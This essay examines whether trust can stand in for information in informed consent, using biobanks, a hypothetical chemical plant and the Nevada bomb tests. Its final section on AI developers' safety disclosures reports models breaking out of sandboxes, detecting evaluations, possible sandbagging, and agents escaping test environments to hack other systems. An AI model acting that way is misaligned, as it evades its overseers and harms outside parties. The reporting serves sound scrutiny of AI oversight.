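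One objection to the second step is that delegation depends on trust but also has limits that the person delegating must understand. Ana has to know that she is entrusting her flat to her brother, and he is not allowed to sell her car too just because he gets a good offer. Barn (2025), in *Consent and its discontents*, argues that UK Biobank's volunteers did not have a clear enough idea of what they were handing over. The biobank explained "health research" to them with examples about disease and treatment, but the uses it has approved include insurance firms training algorithms to predict risk, and research on cognitive ability that later contributed to commercial embryo screening. People may also feel well informed when they are not. In a Canadian survey, *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare*, 78 per cent of biobank participants thought the consent discussion had given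 them sufficient understanding, but only 20 per cent recalled hearing that for-profit drug companies might use their samples.

Martin could reply that a biobank that allows such uses has exceeded its authority, which is a reason to complain about the biobank but does not show that the original consent was invalid. Ana's consent to the sale of her flat was valid even if her brother also sells the car. This reply is fair, but it assumes that the two sides had agreed on some limits. Israel (2024) gives trust a role that fits such limits better, arguing in *Caring for Valid Sexual Consent* that valid consent requires justified trust that the other person will act only within its scope. People cannot trust someone to stay within that scope if they have no idea what it is, so on this view they need understanding as well as trust.

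Dougherty's example of the refugee is a harder case for Martin. The refugee gives a thumbs-up to being pulled from a shelter without knowing that this might cause paralysis. *Contentment is not consent*, an article about the confinement of disabled people, uses the example to argue that valid consent is impossible in such a situation, however much goodwill both sides have. Martin could answer that the refugee knows almost nothing about the medic. If the medic were the refugee's sister and a superb doctor, the gesture might mean "do whatever you think best", which seems closer to valid consent. But the refugee would still have to realise that there was a dangerous choice to leave to the medic. A refugee who thinks the only question is whether to be pulled out now or later has not asked anyone to weigh paralysis against a crushed foot.

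The third step, from delegation to consent, faces a different objection. Ana can leave the details to her brother because he is acting for her and will try to settle them as she would want. A researcher settles them partly according to what the study needs, and also needs volunteers. Matthew Cote, a physician who commented on Segerdahl's blog post, points out that patients trust doctors to do what is best for them. A researcher cannot honestly say that joining a trial is best for the patient, because the trial exists to find out whether the treatment works. A risk-imposer such as the chemical company is even less like Ana's brother, since it is building the plant for its own profit.

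Martin's best reply is probably that people can trust someone without expecting that person to promote their interests. The parents in Copenhagen trusted the researchers to do what they had said and to treat the placenta properly. On Hawley's account, believing that the researchers would keep these commitments is enough for trust. It also seems enough for consent in this case, because the researchers could do little else with a placenta that would harm the family. The reply is weaker when the other party must make many decisions that nobody can list beforehand. The company could promise to obey every safety rule and still have to decide how long to keep using a worn valve, which is the kind of decision Ana's brother would make with her in mind.

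Martin's argument therefore seems convincing about details, which trust can settle if people already know roughly what they are handing over and how badly it could go wrong. It is less convincing as a case for doing without that knowledge. Members of the public also seem to think that information makes a difference. In an experiment reported in *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, people judged whether a woman had validly consented to donate her eggs to research. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating was 4.87 if she had received no information, 5.79 if she had received broad information and 6.49 if she had received specific information. Even with no information, the average was above the midpoint, so people did not treat information as all or nothing.

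### Consent as a way of preserving trust

O'Neill and other writers also defend informed consent partly because it helps to maintain trust in medicine. The philosopher Nir Eyal calls the simplest version of this idea the trust-promotion argument. According to this argument, people will not seek medical advice, follow it or join studies unless they trust doctors and hospitals, so it is usually wrong to endanger that trust. Deceiving or coercing patients seriously endangers it, and the usual rules of informed consent are therefore justified.

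Eyal thinks this argument cannot support the rules as people ordinarily understand them. He imagines a nurse alone at night with a sleeping patient. The nurse could add a drug to the patient's drip that the patient has refused but that would probably help. Nobody outside the medical team would know, so public trust probably wouldn't suffer, but giving the drug would clearly violate the patient's right to refuse it. The argument also doesn't easily explain why doctors must tell patients about all the main risks. Like Manson and O'Neill, Eyal thinks that easy access to the facts could deter abuse without full disclosure, at least if patients could start an investigation that might lead to severe penalties.

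Informed consent can even reduce trust. A doctor who discloses that an experimental operation could make her rich may leave the patient more suspicious. Some people also trust doctors too much already. Eyal concludes that either the argument or common-sense morality needs revising.

Eyal asks whether the need to preserve trust explains why doctors must obtain informed consent. Kongsholm and Kappel, like Martin, ask instead whether a patient who trusts the doctor can thereby give valid consent. Someone could accept all of Eyal's objections and still think that the parents in Copenhagen validly gave away their placentas. A hospital might also insist on full explanations to keep the public's trust, even if its more trusting patients could have consented without them.

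The example of the nurse is still a useful warning to defenders of trust-based consent that trusting someone is not the same as giving them permission. The sleeping patient may trust the hospital completely but has refused the drug. Even a person who would happily leave every detail to a doctor must have the chance to say no.

### Why trust is easier to defend in medicine

Patients who trust a doctor or researcher without reading the form are usually relying on other protections too. One is the duty of loyalty, which the court cited in *Canterbury v. Spence*. Another is the assurance that staff gave patients at the Argentine site that refusing to join a trial would not affect their HIV care. A doctor's duties make it more reasonable for patients to leave details to the doctor, but they do not remove the conflict Cote describes between treating patients and recruiting them.

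Ethics review brings in people who do not need to recruit volunteers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that federally funded research in the United States usually has to undergo a review of its consent procedures. The parents in Copenhagen trusted that ethical guidelines would protect them, and the regional ethics committee did not let researchers approach people again after they had said no. A parent who signed without reading could therefore reasonably assume that somebody else had read the documents and had the power to object.

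Doctors and researchers also face legal liability. Patients can use a lack of informed consent to help establish negligence or battery, so a doctor who abuses their trust risks a lawsuit as well as a bad reputation. This is the kind of deterrence Eyal describes, and it protects even patients who never sue.

People can also usually leave a study they have joined, which makes misplaced trust less harmful. UK Biobank lets its volunteers withdraw at any time and for any reason. But Barn points out that withdrawing cannot remove their data from studies that have already used it, and that volunteers who have lost mental capacity cannot withdraw at all. The other protections can also weaken. An in-house committee has replaced the independent council that once monitored whether UK Biobank was keeping to its purpose. Heather Widdows, an early critic whom Barn cites, had warned that a model based on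 trust would be only as strong as these safeguards.

A person with even an imperfect right to withdraw can use it without anyone else's agreement. But a resident who stopped trusting the company after the plant opened would have to move house or persuade the town to close the plant.

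## Consent given on the word of the party that wants it

The residents have no loyal doctor, no ethics committee and no easy way to leave, so a great deal depends on whether they can believe the company. Five premises lead to the conclusion that if they consent on its word alone, their consent is not informed:

1. Consent to a risk is informed only if the person's beliefs about the risk are adequately grounded, meaning that the person has good enough reasons for them.
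2. The residents' beliefs about the plant's danger rest only on the company's word.
3. The company gains if the residents agree, and they are in a position to know this.
4. A known stake defeats the support that a speaker's bare word gives, unless independent evidence restores it.
5. The residents have no such evidence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the residents' consent is informed has to reject at least one of them.

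### Who would reject the premises

Millum and Bromwich would reject premise 1, at least as a condition of valid consent. On their view, a resident must understand what the company is asking permission to do, but doesn't need good reason to believe the danger is slight. Premise 1 should at least make an exception for people like Dawn, who ignored a clear consent form, but that exception wouldn't cover the residents, because they never had the chance to get good grounds for believing the danger was slight.

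Another objection is that people make their own decisions on poor evidence all the time. Someone who campaigns against a new road because she wrongly thinks it will flood the school is still acting for herself, and so is a resident who votes for the plant on a mistaken belief. This is true, but if the resident voted for the plant because she thought the danger was slight, her vote can be her own decision without being consent to a serious danger.

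Defenders of trust-based consent may not need to reject premise 1. Burgess (2025) complains in *Reconstituting informed consent to be relational* that the usual model sets unrealistic goals, emphasises paperwork and often displaces the responsibilities of institutions and professionals. Burgess wants more emphasis on trustworthiness and less on comprehension, and Martin counts trustworthiness as a kind of information. But a resident with good evidence that the company is honest and competent also has good reason to believe what it says about the danger. Burgess and Martin could therefore accept premise 1 and argue, against premise 5, that people often have such evidence.

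Premise 2 is true of the valve records but not of everything the residents know. They may know from the news that most chemical plants run for decades without a disaster. Suppose that 95 in 100 such plants are only slightly dangerous. A resident who knew this could be 95 per cent confident that the danger was slight before the company said anything. If, as before, 99 per cent of companies with slight dangers call them slight and 80 per cent of companies with serious dangers also call them slight, the company's statement should raise her confidence only to about 96 per cent. Her belief would be well grounded, but almost entirely because of what she already knew.

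This reply works well for an old industry with a public record of accidents, but poorly for a new kind of plant, which has no such record, and for slow leaks, which rarely reach the news. The resident also has to ask where the figure of 95 came from, because if the industry's trade association supplied it, she is again relying on an interested party.

The company clearly gains if people consent. It could reply to premise 3 that it would also lose from a disaster, so it has no reason to seek consent to a dangerous plant. Like Hardin's account of trust, this reply holds for burst tanks but not for leaks that nobody would trace to the plant. The stake also need not be financial, since a government department that believes in its own programme can want consent as badly as any company.

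Premise 4 is too strong, because a defeater can weaken the support for a belief without removing it. The word of an interested party often carries a little information, as in the cheap-talk models. Some philosophers, called reliabilists, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source, even if the believer can't tell that the source is reliable. On that view, residents could be justified in believing a reliable company without any evidence about it. But many reliabilists make an exception for people who have a reason to doubt the source, and the residents have such a reason.

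The argument also works if premise 4 is weakened to say that the remaining support is too little for the decision. Suppose the plant would save a resident $2,000 a year in local taxes, and that living beside a seriously dangerous plant would be as bad for her as losing $20,000 a year. She should agree only if the chance of serious danger is below 10 per cent. If she first puts that chance at 50 per cent, the company's assurance lowers her estimate to about 45 per cent, which is still far too high for her to agree. The assurance could change her decision only if her first estimate were between 10 and about 12 per cent.

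The company would certainly reject premise 5 and point to its safety awards and years in business. The premise is true in the plant case because nobody outside the company has seen the records, but in real towns it is probably the premise most often false. For example, an insurer might read the valve records and still offer the company cheap cover, putting its own money behind the claim that the danger is slight. The offer would be good evidence about explosions but weaker evidence about slow leaks, since an insurer pays only for harm that victims can prove the plant caused.

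Even if all the premises are true, the residents could still knowingly accept an unknown danger, as Keren and Lev's proposal would allow. The company would have to tell them that this is what they were being asked to accept, and it would have to share what it knew. If it withheld that knowledge, the danger would be unknown only to the residents, as it was to the volunteer in the second drug case.

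### Four versions of the plant case

The company's honesty and the residents' evidence can vary separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust similarly counts trust as well-grounded only if the trusted party is trustworthy, and treats whether the trust is justified as a separate question. Suppose the residents trust the company and vote yes in all four versions below. In the versions where the company is trustworthy, the danger is slight and its summary leaves out nothing important, while in the others the company hides valve failures that would have made the residents refuse.

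| | Residents have good evidence that the company is trustworthy | Residents have no good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is trustworthy** | An independent engineer has checked the records and found them in order | They like the manager |
| **Company is not trustworthy** | An independent engineer has checked the records, but the company forged them | They like the manager |

The main accounts of consent agree about three of these versions. Some verdicts in the next table are inferences, because these philosophers did not discuss the plant.

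| Is the consent valid? | Honest company, good evidence | Honest company, no evidence | Deceiver, good evidence | Deceiver, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | Yes | No | No | No |
| Manson and O'Neill | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Bromwich and Millum | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dougherty | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Martin | Yes | No | Probably not | No |

The residents who trusted a forger did everything one could ask of them. They had a competent outsider check the records instead of taking the company's word. Premise 5 is false in their case, so the five-premise argument gives no reason to call their consent uninformed. But all the accounts in the table count against the validity of that consent. Faden and Beauchamp would say that the company controlled the decision, Manson and O'Neill that it did not communicate honestly, and Dougherty that it failed in a duty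 to help the residents decide. For Martin, the residents had misinformation about the company's trustworthiness, which presumably does not count as information.

The verdict seems right, even though the residents' belief was reasonable. They were not careless, but the company is asking to be released from a duty, and it cannot earn that release by forging records, however convincingly. Good grounds for belief are therefore not enough for valid consent, because the company also has to be honest.

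If the company and the engineer had instead both misread the records carelessly, Bromwich and Millum could accept the consent and Dougherty could not, as in the earlier case of carelessness. A company might also be willing to lie but never need to, because its records are good. If it tells the residents everything and the engineer confirms it, most of these accounts give no reason to call the consent invalid. That is plausible if the residents are agreeing only to the danger described. But if they are also leaving thirty years of decisions about worn valves to the company, they are relying on a company that will lie as soon as it benefits from lying.

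Philosophers disagree most about groundless trust in an honest company. Bromwich and Millum's side has some appeal. Nobody has hidden anything from the residents, and it seems unfair that an honest company should lose its permission because its neighbours are poor judges of character. On the other side, the residents would have voted the same way for a dishonest company with an equally pleasant manager, so their way of deciding gave them no protection against deception.

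The best answer probably depends on why the residents have no evidence. If the company offered to open its records and nobody came, the residents chose to go without evidence, and their consent can be valid under Dougherty's Voluntary Ignorance Principle. If the company kept its records closed, it knew that a dishonest company would have said the same things, and it denied the residents the means to check whether it was honest. The residents may really have consented to the slight danger the company described, but they were not in a position to know whether that description was true.

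### When the company also supplies the evidence of its honesty

Suppose the residents ask for evidence that the company is trustworthy, and the manager replies that it has won safety awards, that its auditors are satisfied and that it values honesty. If the residents learn all this only from him, these claims need support as much as the claim that "the danger is slight". Relying on them would be circular, because the residents would believe the company is trustworthy on the strength of statements they accept because they already trust it.

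If every company, honest or dishonest, says it is honest, Goldman's likelihood ratio for that statement is 1, and the statement should not change anyone's mind.

The company's known stake puts the residents in a position similar to that of someone who learns that a drug has been distorting their vision and has to find another way of checking what they see. A defender of the company might reply that all evidence is circular in the end, since nobody can check their eyesight without looking at something, and few people stop believing their eyes for that reason. But people don't usually have a reason to doubt their eyes comparable to the company's stake.

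Evidence from the company is circular only if it would look the same were the company dishonest. If the manager gives residents the phone number of a mayor whose town has had a plant for ten years, the mayor's opinion does not come from the company. But a company with twenty plants could pick the three happiest mayors, so the residents would need a full list of its plants, which they could check for completeness against a public register of permits.

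The Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics (2017) says that telling people about the ethics of planned research is a concrete way to show responsibility, respect and trustworthiness. This is sensible advice for honest researchers, but dishonest ones can follow it too. *Proxies of Trustworthiness* offers health researchers a framework for assessing signs of trustworthiness and replacing those that do not serve the right values. If a company used the framework to judge its own signs, residents would still have only the company's word that those signs were good.

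### The Nevada bomb tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the US government exploded more than a hundred atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Radioactive fallout drifted over communities in southern Utah, northern Arizona and southeastern Nevada, and people there learned about the danger largely from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests. Thousands of copies of its booklet *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region* (1955) went out through schools, post offices and motels. The booklet said that the tests had hurt nobody outside the site and advised, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." It told anyone with doubts to ask the Commission's own radiation monitors. A longer booklet from the Commission, *Atomic tests in Nevada* (1957), repeated most of this advice.

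Nearly 1,200 people later sued, and in *Allen v. United States* the trial judge compared the booklets with the agency's files (Jenkins, 1984). In 1954 an internal committee had listed eleven tests that posed a significant hazard, reported that the public did not have adequate information about the danger, and written that there was "no threshold to significant injury in this field". The 1955 booklet did not mention cancer or leukaemia. The 1957 booklet said that the body repairs the effects of radiation almost as fast as they occur, but a contractor's manual for test site workers, issued at about the same time, said there was no proof that living tissue tolerates even natural levels. After a test in May 1953, a monitor in St. George, Utah, found that an hour outdoors would give more radiation than workers were normally allowed in a week. He showered repeatedly and bought new clothes, but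 nobody advised the townspeople to do the same. Officials may still have believed the danger was slight, since the 1954 committee was fairly certain that doses within its recommended limit would cause no significant injury. But ACHRE, a presidential advisory committee on Cold War radiation experiments, found that the agency's officials had privately cited public relations and legal liability as reasons for secrecy while saying publicly that secrecy should be limited to national security.

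Many residents had some reason to trust a government agency that was not selling anything, so their trust was perhaps closer to reasonable than groundless, even though the agency was untrustworthy. But nobody had asked for their consent. The 1955 booklet thanked them for having "accepted the inconvenience or the risk without fuss", although its appendix called the public's exposure involuntary. Jenkins concluded that the agency had wrongly denied them the chance to judge the risk for themselves and to choose whether to stay or leave. He ruled against the government on nine of the 24 claims he tried. Logan (1987), in *Allen v. United States*, reversed those rulings for the appeals court because the law made the government immune from such suits. The court did not decide whether the government had failed in a duty or caused the illnesses.

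### What could break the circle

People downwind of the tests would have had better reason to believe the agency if outsiders had been able to show when it was wrong. The same is true of the residents and the company. Four conditions mainly help the residents decide what to believe, and a fifth, the power to refuse or withdraw, mainly makes their consent count.

| Condition | Support for belief | Support for consent |
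|---|---|---|
| A record that outsiders can check | Shows whether the company's figures are true and complete | Gives residents facts they need for the decision |
| Access for critics | Brings out what the company omitted | Lets residents hear the case for refusing |
| Penalties for falsehood | Make an assurance better evidence, because lying costs more | Little, since paying for a wrong does not make it permitted |
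| Freedom for insiders to speak | Makes their silence informative | Little directly |
| A real power to refuse or withdraw | Some, if the company would lose the plant when caught | Essential |

A checkable record has to show omissions as well as errors. The company could send its valve counts every month to a body it does not control, before anyone knows which months will look bad. Residents may be willing to help make such a record. In 1957 almost all of the roughly 300 people in Alamo, Nevada, agreed to wear film badges to measure their radiation exposure, though they still depended on the testing programme to interpret the badges. The Environmental Protection Agency later ran monitoring stations in communities near the test site, which let residents check what the government told them.

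Critics need access to the same records, and enough expertise to use them, because an environmental group that can only say it is worried adds little to what residents already know. If the group can show them that the company's summary leaves out two plants, residents can ask the company why and see whether it answers.

The penalty needed to deter a false assurance depends on the chance of getting caught. If the assurance is worth $50 million to the company and there is one chance in ten that anyone will prove it false, the penalty has to exceed $500 million before lying stops being profitable. If the lie were certain to be exposed, just over $50 million would be enough. Fines therefore deter false assurances about explosions fairly well, but they work badly for slow leaks unless someone also keeps a record of the groundwater. Legal immunity in the Nevada case made the government's assurances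 even weaker evidence, because it removed one penalty for getting them wrong.

Insiders' freedom to speak can make a large difference even if none of them uses it. Suppose twenty engineers know how dangerous the plant is, and each would independently have a 10 per cent chance of warning the town if the danger were serious. The chance that at least one would speak is then 88 per cent. If a confidentiality agreement cuts each engineer's chance to 1 per cent, the chance of any warning falls to 18 per cent.

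Assume also that nobody raises a false alarm, and take the resident who starts out thinking that serious danger is 50 per cent likely. If the engineers are free to speak and all stay quiet, she should lower that to about 11 per cent. The company's assurance would then bring it to about 9 per cent, just below the 10 per cent at which she should agree. If the engineers are under the confidentiality agreement, their silence lowers it only to 45 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate how much the engineers' silence should reassure her, since people who work together tend to share the same fears and blind spots.

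The 1954 committee on the Nevada tests treated outspoken insiders as an obstacle. One reason it gave for the public not accepting the tests was that scientists who worked on the programme, or had done so, disagreed with the official view. That disagreement was some of the best evidence available to people living downwind.

No amount of information can replace the power to refuse. If the residents had read every valve record but the company could build the plant without their agreement, they would be well informed about a danger forced on them. They also need a way to withdraw their consent, because evidence of greater danger may emerge after the vote. The town could grant a licence that ends after five years unless residents renew it. Letting the licence end would not undo past exposure, though, and by then many residents might work at the plant and find it hard to vote no.

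A town probably does not need all four conditions that support belief. A complete record that competent critics have checked could be enough, even if the fines were small. Residents could then reasonably trust the company on details they have not examined, as people do when they delegate, provided they know roughly what they are leaving to the company and can still say no. This trust should also pass Baier's test, because the company could explain all these arrangements to residents without giving them a reason to stop trusting it.

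An honest company can benefit from these conditions because they let residents tell it apart from dishonest ones. If it refuses all of them, residents can treat the refusal as evidence against it, much as they would silence about the valve records. Trade secrets might justify some refusals, but they would rarely justify barring its engineers from talking about leaks.

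## What AI developers tell the public about risk, and what outsiders can check

The companies that build the most capable AI models are in much the same position as the chemical company. They know more than anyone else about how their models behave, they profit when people accept those models, and much of what the public hears about the dangers comes from them. But outsiders can check more than the residents could. Anyone can experiment with a released model, government institutes have tested some models before release, and laws in California and the European Union require developers to disclose some safety information.

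### The documents and their authors

Developers describe the risks of their models mainly in three kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and reports what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. A risk report argues that the danger remaining after all precautions is acceptably low. A safety framework sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. The developer writes all three documents and chooses most of the tests.

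In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security (November 2026) reports some of the evidence in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In one set of tests the model worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. It used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

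That looks like a great improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also remarked more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version and reported the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety if the model suspects a test, just as a low failure count would be if the plant's valves worked better on inspection days. Most readers have to take the 3.1 per cent on trust. Still, Anthropic disclosed a weakness in its own evidence, which a company that only wanted to reassure them would probably have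 left out.

Outside testers rarely see enough to replace the developer's account. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and found that most evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. Those who saw confidential information usually worked under private contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their evaluations. Evaluators also depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. So even when an outsider runs the test, the developer can have some of the power it would have if it designed the test itself.

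### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the law, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), some safety information goes to the public and some goes to the state.

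| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| The safety framework, and any material change to it with a justification | The public |
| A summary of the risk assessment for each new model, including how far outsiders took part | The public |
| Summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | The same office; from 2027 the state publishes anonymised yearly summaries |
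| Protected warnings from employees | The state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers; from 2027 the state publishes anonymised yearly summaries |

Developers may black out parts of their public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. This requirement partly meets one condition of Milgrom's disclosure model, that the hearer can tell when the speaker is withholding something. It doesn't cover results that the developer never put in the document.

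SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A false assurance is therefore illegal if it was unreasonable, even if the developer believed it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. If there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will prove a statement false, that penalty deters only falsehoods worth less than $100,000 to the company. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worries that companies will respond to the ban by avoiding talk of catastrophic risk. That could well happen in interviews and blog posts, but large developers still have to publish their risk summaries.

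The protection for whistleblowers is narrow too. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to officials or their superiors, not to journalists. An older Californian law gives other employees some protection when they report violations. In the plant case, the silence of twenty engineers was good evidence of safety because any of them could have warned the town. Silence is much weaker evidence when the public hears only a yearly summary of warnings.

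California legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules, and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. The amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's bill originally required third-party auditors too, but legislators removed the requirement.

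Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but the public records law will not cover these reports either, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). As of early December 2026, the state was still building its capacity to read them. Its new oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General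 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

The European Union's AI Act has heavier penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). Developers who sign a code of practice must, among other things, keep a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Reuters (December 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their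 AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The public learns little from any of this about models that developers use only inside their own companies, for instance to write code or help train the next model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that SB 53 and the European code both touch on such use, but that neither specifies what developers should disclose about it or make public. Customers cannot test these models, so the public has to rely on the developer's word more than it does for released models, even though the law requires less disclosure.

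### How firm the promises are

SB 53 makes it an offence for a large developer to break its own safety framework, so a lot depends on what the framework commits it to. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined the framework that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in April 2025. They sorted its provisions by strength, from those that allow an action to those that require it, and found none that required OpenAI to evaluate any risk. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate can reject its recommendations or decide without it. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

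Some of their criticisms seem unfair. They object that the framework prioritizes only three of 24 categories of AI risk, but OpenAI wrote it for sudden, severe harms, and the 24 include environmental harm and unequal performance across social groups. They also infer that the framework encourages releasing models with "medium" dangerous capabilities because OpenAI dropped that label as having no practical role, but dropping a label does little to encourage release.

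Their point about the chief executive is stronger, and SB 53 does not fully address it. If the framework allows the chief executive to overrule the safety group, doing so complies with the framework.

A developer can also change its promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of twelve developers' published safety frameworks, promise by promise. For eight revisions that came with a changelog or announcement, Zhu checked whether someone reading it would have learned of each change that mattered.

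| What the developer's own account disclosed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the general kind of commitment, or that it had changed but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing that would identify the change | 118 | 30% |

Google DeepMind's safety policy had defined a threshold for models that speed up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", while DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its capability levels. OpenAI had committed in its own policy to continue enabling outside research and government access. The next version made third-party evaluation discretionary, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

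Zhu traced twelve revisions, including four by xAI that came with no account of the changes. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and some of the old ones may have deserved to go. Their accounts failed to fully identify 70 per cent of the weakenings but only 52 per cent of the strengthenings, a difference that is harder to explain away.

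Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since people who write changelogs may simply be proud of what they have added. The exact figures are uncertain. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputes, and the only other coders were versions of Claude, whose maker wrote some of the frameworks under study. The coders often disagreed about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, though they agreed fairly well about which changes went unmentioned.

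SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the European code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that neither requirement addresses the problem, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it altered. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would solve most of this problem. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions but not for its largest. That revision contained 86 material changes, and Anthropic did not identify 27 of them at all in its account, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

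### What outsiders found in one safety case

Sometimes a developer publishes its whole argument, so outsiders can examine the reasoning even if they cannot see all the data. DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

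*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by a team of six, who each worked on it about one day a week for three months. They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The residents would likewise not have known exactly what "slight" meant.

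The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 defective trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody had hidden anything in either case. Ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous mistake, as these examples show, but they are less directly relevant to deliberate sabotage, which was DeepMind's subject.

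Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

The review was demanding, perhaps too demanding. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, and applied standards suited to a release decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make one. They also praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and some of its weak points, which made their criticisms possible.

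Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to go much further and inspect confidential records, interview staff and test models that the public cannot use. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, such as the review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, an evaluation group. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so by their account no audit available in early 2026 could have given the public that assurance.

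Auditors can also have a stake. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapse of Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Several of the group work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, and might gain if more companies bought audits. But unlike the chemical company's assurances, their proposal would make their own claims easier to check.

### Incidents that came out late

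*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one June incident, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

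Either OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the breach until September, or the company knew earlier and withheld the news from the people responsible for the data. In both cases, Australians relied on OpenAI for about three months to notice and report a breach they did not know about.

The public heard much sooner about an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the attack the same month, but it could hardly have hidden it for long, because Hugging Face could investigate its own systems. If an agent misbehaves only inside the company, outsiders could take much longer to find out.

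California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but disclosed only 27 publicly. No court has tested these figures yet, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. If the figures are right, though, the public has seen at most about a third of the incidents and would not know how OpenAI chose which ones to disclose.

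The incident-reporting laws might not have closed this gap. Most of California's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or damage above $1 billion. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies.

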